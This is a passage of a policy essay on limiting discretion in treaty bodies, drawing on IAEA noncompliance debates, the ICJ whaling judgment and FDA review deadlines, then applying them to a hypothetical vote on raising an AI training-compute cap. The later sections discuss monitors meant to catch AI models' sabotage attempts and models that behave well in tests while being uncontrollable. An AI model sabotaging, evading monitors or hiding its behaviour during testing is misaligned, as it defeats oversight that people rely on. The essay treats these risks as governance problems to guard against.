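The IAEA's Board has worked for decades with a standard that leaves it discretion, because its member governments have never defined noncompliance. Two former officials disagree about what to do about the missing definition.

The Director General sends the Board an annual report on safeguards everywhere and, occasionally, a special report on one state. Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat every special report as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General explicitly says otherwise. The state concerned could then no longer argue, as Iran did, that the inspectors had never accused it.

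One objection is that inspectors might avoid an automatic accusation by mentioning a breach only briefly in the annual report. Goldschmidt thinks they would not risk this, because a hidden weapons programme might come to light later and ruin the agency's credibility. He adds that a report need not harm a state that cooperates. His view is plausible, but it assumes inspectors fear future embarrassment more than the anger of a powerful member state today.

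Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, argues for judgement in *Defining Noncompliance*. He rejects Goldschmidt's approach as too rigid and warns that it could send the Security Council cases with no bearing on international peace. He says that "judgment does not necessarily entail politicization" if the Board follows published guidelines. The Board would ask whether a state had diverted material or obstructed inspectors, whether its programme had possible links to weapons, whether it had secretly produced fissile material (the kind that can fuel a bomb), and whether it intended to produce more. The Board would not need certainty, because governments that waited for it might wait until the state had a weapon.

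Libya is an easy case under both approaches. It meets four of Carlson's five factors, all except obstruction, and Goldschmidt calls its noncompliance indisputable.

Goldschmidt's rule and Carlson's table lead to different results for South Korea. Under Goldschmidt's rule, the Director General's special report of 2004 would have counted as a report of noncompliance. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to make a finding of noncompliance, even years later, and then treat South Korea as gently as it had treated Libya. In Carlson's table, South Korea meets only one factor, undeclared production of fissile material, so the Board could reasonably have decided not to make a finding. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, attributes the failures of South Korea and Egypt to problems such as poor training and regulators who lacked independence.

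But two fair-minded governments could apply Carlson's criteria to the South Korean case and disagree. He also treats concealment, and work on enrichment or plutonium, as signs that a failure to declare was deliberate. South Korea had worked on both enrichment and plutonium, and Goldschmidt thinks some of its early conduct looked like concealment.

Goldschmidt's approach seems better for findings of breach, mainly because the Libya case showed that the Board could have acknowledged South Korea's breach and still been lenient. Carlson himself writes that Iran's noncompliance was clear in 2003 and that governments delayed the finding because they feared what Iran would do next. That fear was a good reason to choose the response carefully, but it did not justify leaving the facts unstated. Goldschmidt's rule would move much of the judgement from governments to inspectors, who would still decide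 when a collection of smaller problems deserved a special report.

The standard safeguards agreement says that the Board "may" report a state. Carlson argues that the negotiators chose this word to let the Board act in unclear cases, not to let it keep quiet about a breach it had found. An AI treaty should use "shall" wherever its drafters intend a duty.

### How a court reviewed science without ruling on it

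Another way to control discretion is to let outsiders review the ruling. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment (2014) is a useful model because the judges had to assess a scientific claim without being scientists.

The whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan used this exemption during the moratorium. Its second Antarctic programme, which began in 2005, aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued, arguing that this was not science.

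The Court held that the exemption could not depend simply on Japan's own view of what it was doing. It asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Australia proposed four criteria for genuine research, including peer review. The judges rejected them as a legal definition and offered none of their own. They also declined to judge whether Japan's objectives were scientifically important or whether it had chosen the best methods.

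Instead, they compared Japan's programme with Japan's reasons for it. The target for minke whales was about double that of the previous programme, although the two had similar objectives. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to be useful. Japan had no studies of whether other methods could replace some of the killing. In the 2012–13 season its fleet killed 103 minke whales, but Japan kept the target at 850 and maintained that the research was on course. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned its objectives.

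The Court accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research, but ruled twelve to four that the permits were not "for purposes of" such research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the Court's method. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objects that the majority applied an "extraneous and undefined standard of review" when it should have relied on the treaty and its guidelines. *The ICJ Whaling Case* (Gogarty and Lawrence, 2017) argues that the Court was too timid, because it tested the programme only against Japan's own objectives and missed a chance to interpret "scientific research".

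The second criticism matters more for AI. Suppose a company claims only that its monitoring system catches 90% of a model's sabotage attempts, and proves this with excellent tests. A court that took the objective as given would approve the system, although missing one attempt in ten may make it far too weak. The treaty would have to set the objective, and judges could then check whether the panel's tests were a reasonable way to show that a method met it.

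Review would also have to be faster than in the whaling case. Australia filed its case in May 2010 and won in March 2014, and the hunting continued in the meantime. An AI treaty could suspend a clearance until the review was over. A government that loses may also avoid further cases. In 2015 Japan excluded disputes about marine life from the Court's jurisdiction and began a new research hunt with a target of 333 minke whales a year.

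### Ways to narrow discretion

Drafters have at least seven tools, and each has a cost.

| Limit on discretion | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | New demands after a party has met the old ones | Developers can aim at the wording, and the criteria age |
| Written reasons | Unexplained differences between similar cases | Time, and possible leaks of dangerous technical detail |
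| Published dissents | A false appearance of agreement | Pressure on members whose votes are public |
| Recusal | Members judging their own case | Fewer experts, or on a council of two, only the accuser |
| Time limits | Refusal by endless delay | Rushed rulings |
| Small reversible steps | One very large mistake | More votes and slower benefits |
| Automatic re-examination | Mistakes that last because nobody reopens them | Repeated disputes and uncertainty for developers |

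Deciding how far in advance to fix the criteria is difficult. Finke would wait until the restrictions had been in force for a while, so that governments could first see how safety research fared under them. Criteria fixed then would probably be more accurate, but governments would also have a better idea of whose companies the criteria would help.

Instead of requiring interested members to recuse themselves, a body can balance them against each other. At the International Court of Justice, a government with no judge of its own nationality may appoint one for the case. In the whaling case, Australia's appointee voted for Australia's main claim and the Japanese judge voted against it, so their votes cancelled out. Without them the vote would have been eleven to three. This works on a bench of sixteen because the other fourteen judges decide the case, but a council of two would deadlock.

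Time limits have the best-documented drawback. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and those drugs later had more safety warnings and withdrawals. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives figures from an earlier study, in which 14% of 97 drugs approved close to the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Carpenter cautioned that the study could not show whether the deadlines had caused the problems. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be more dangerous. Still, the deadlines may do harm even though they are fairly soft, in that a drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses one. A panel on AI should be free to answer "not yet shown" when its time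 runs out.

Raising the compute limit in small steps reduces how much depends on each vote. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a tenfold rise in the limit is equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress. Splitting it into two rises of about 3.2 times each would allow roughly one year's progress at a time, and the panel could study the models trained after the first rise before voting on the second.

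### When discretion is tolerable

The WHO's Director-General could overrule most of his advisers on mpox without much danger, because a mistake would have done limited harm and he had no obvious stake in the outcome. Discretion over the sanctions on Iraq was much riskier, because outsiders could not easily check whether the weapons were gone and a government with a veto wanted more than disarmament. Iraq could not withdraw from the sanctions, but it stopped cooperating.

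Discretion is easier to tolerate if people can detect and reverse a wrong ruling, if the deciders do not gain from it, and if the losing side would rather stay than leave. The third condition matters even when mistakes can be corrected. Whaling catch limits can be changed from one season to the next, but Japan still left the International Whaling Commission. A losing side that stays can also do damage, as the United States did by blocking new judges at the World Trade Organization.

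The ability to correct mistakes is probably the most important of these, because it limits the harm a self-interested decider can do. It may be missing when a board clears an AI system that humans might not be able to control. Such a system could behave well in tests and for some time afterwards, so nobody would be able to tell a false clearance from a correct one until it was too late to switch the system off.

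Lowering the limit again would not remove the models that developers had already trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for many of these models, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could feasibly stop people from using them. They want to halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police the running of models as well as their training. Keeping a new model in a guarded data centre would help only if the guards could control it, and the board would still be trying to establish whether they could.

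The other two conditions look doubtful as well. The most influential governments would host the companies that gain from a clearance, and an impatient major power could leave if it lost the vote.

A board should have little discretion to declare the condition met and more discretion to refuse, since it can correct a mistaken refusal while the agreement lasts. But opponents may keep finding new objections, as they did over whaling. A treaty could require every government that votes against clearance to state what evidence would change its vote, and hold it to that answer unless new information emerged.

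### A request to raise the limit tenfold

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and allows 10²⁵ once reliable methods exist for controlling models of that size. A scientific panel makes findings by seven votes out of nine, and a board of ten governments decides by eight votes. All the numbers here are invented. J1 to J8 mark the points where competent, honest people could decide differently on the same evidence.

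The governments define "reliable" before anyone asks for a rise. A monitor (an AI system that watches another model) must miss fewer than 3% of staged sabotage attempts. They use judgement (J1) to choose sabotage as the main danger and 3% as the bound, but they make these choices before they know whom they will favour.

On 1 March a member state requests the increase. Nobody may train a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP, so the evidence has to come from smaller ones. Testers stage 1,000 attempts at each size:

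| Training compute | Attempts the monitor missed |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 |

The number of missed attempts triples each time. If it triples once more, the monitor will miss 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%, which meets the criterion. The panel has to decide whether staged sabotage resembles what a model would do on its own (J2) and whether the trend will continue (J3). It also decides that a member who left the monitor's developer four years ago may take part (J4).

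The panel finds by seven votes to two that the criterion is met, and publishes its reasons and the dissent. The dissenters point out that the whole trend is based on 13 missed attempts. With 9 misses in 1,000, the true rate at 10²⁴ FLOP could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.7%. Tripling those figures gives a range of 1.2% to 5.1% at 10²⁵, so the monitor might well fail.

A review tribunal then has thirty days to ask, as in the whaling case, whether the tests were a reasonable way to support the finding (J5). Without recalculating the trend, the tribunal asks why the panel ignored older models that developers had trained above the limit before the agreement began. The panel has given no reason, so the tribunal sends the finding back. The panel tests an older model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the monitor misses 21 attempts in 1,000. The panel confirms its finding by the same vote, but warns that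 better algorithms would make a new model trained with the same compute more capable.

Six governments on the board vote for the increase, three vote against and one abstains. The increase needed eight votes, so the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP. Each government has weighed the panel's finding against its own view of the danger (J6), and perhaps against its companies' interests. The opponents have to state what would change their minds, and they ask for 10,000 attempts and a plausible range entirely below 3%.

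The agreement requires a review after a year. By then the monitor has missed 70 of 10,000 attempts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a miss rate of about 1.6% to 2.7% at 10²⁵ if the rate still triples. More testing has narrowed the range but has not shown that the tripling will continue. The board therefore votes eight to two for a smaller rise, to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (J7), which will lapse after a year unless eight members renew it.

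If the trend holds, the monitor should miss about 12 attempts in 1,000 on the new models. If it misses 17, the panel must decide whether the increase is chance or an early sign that control is getting harder, since a count that high would occur by chance about one time in ten (J8).
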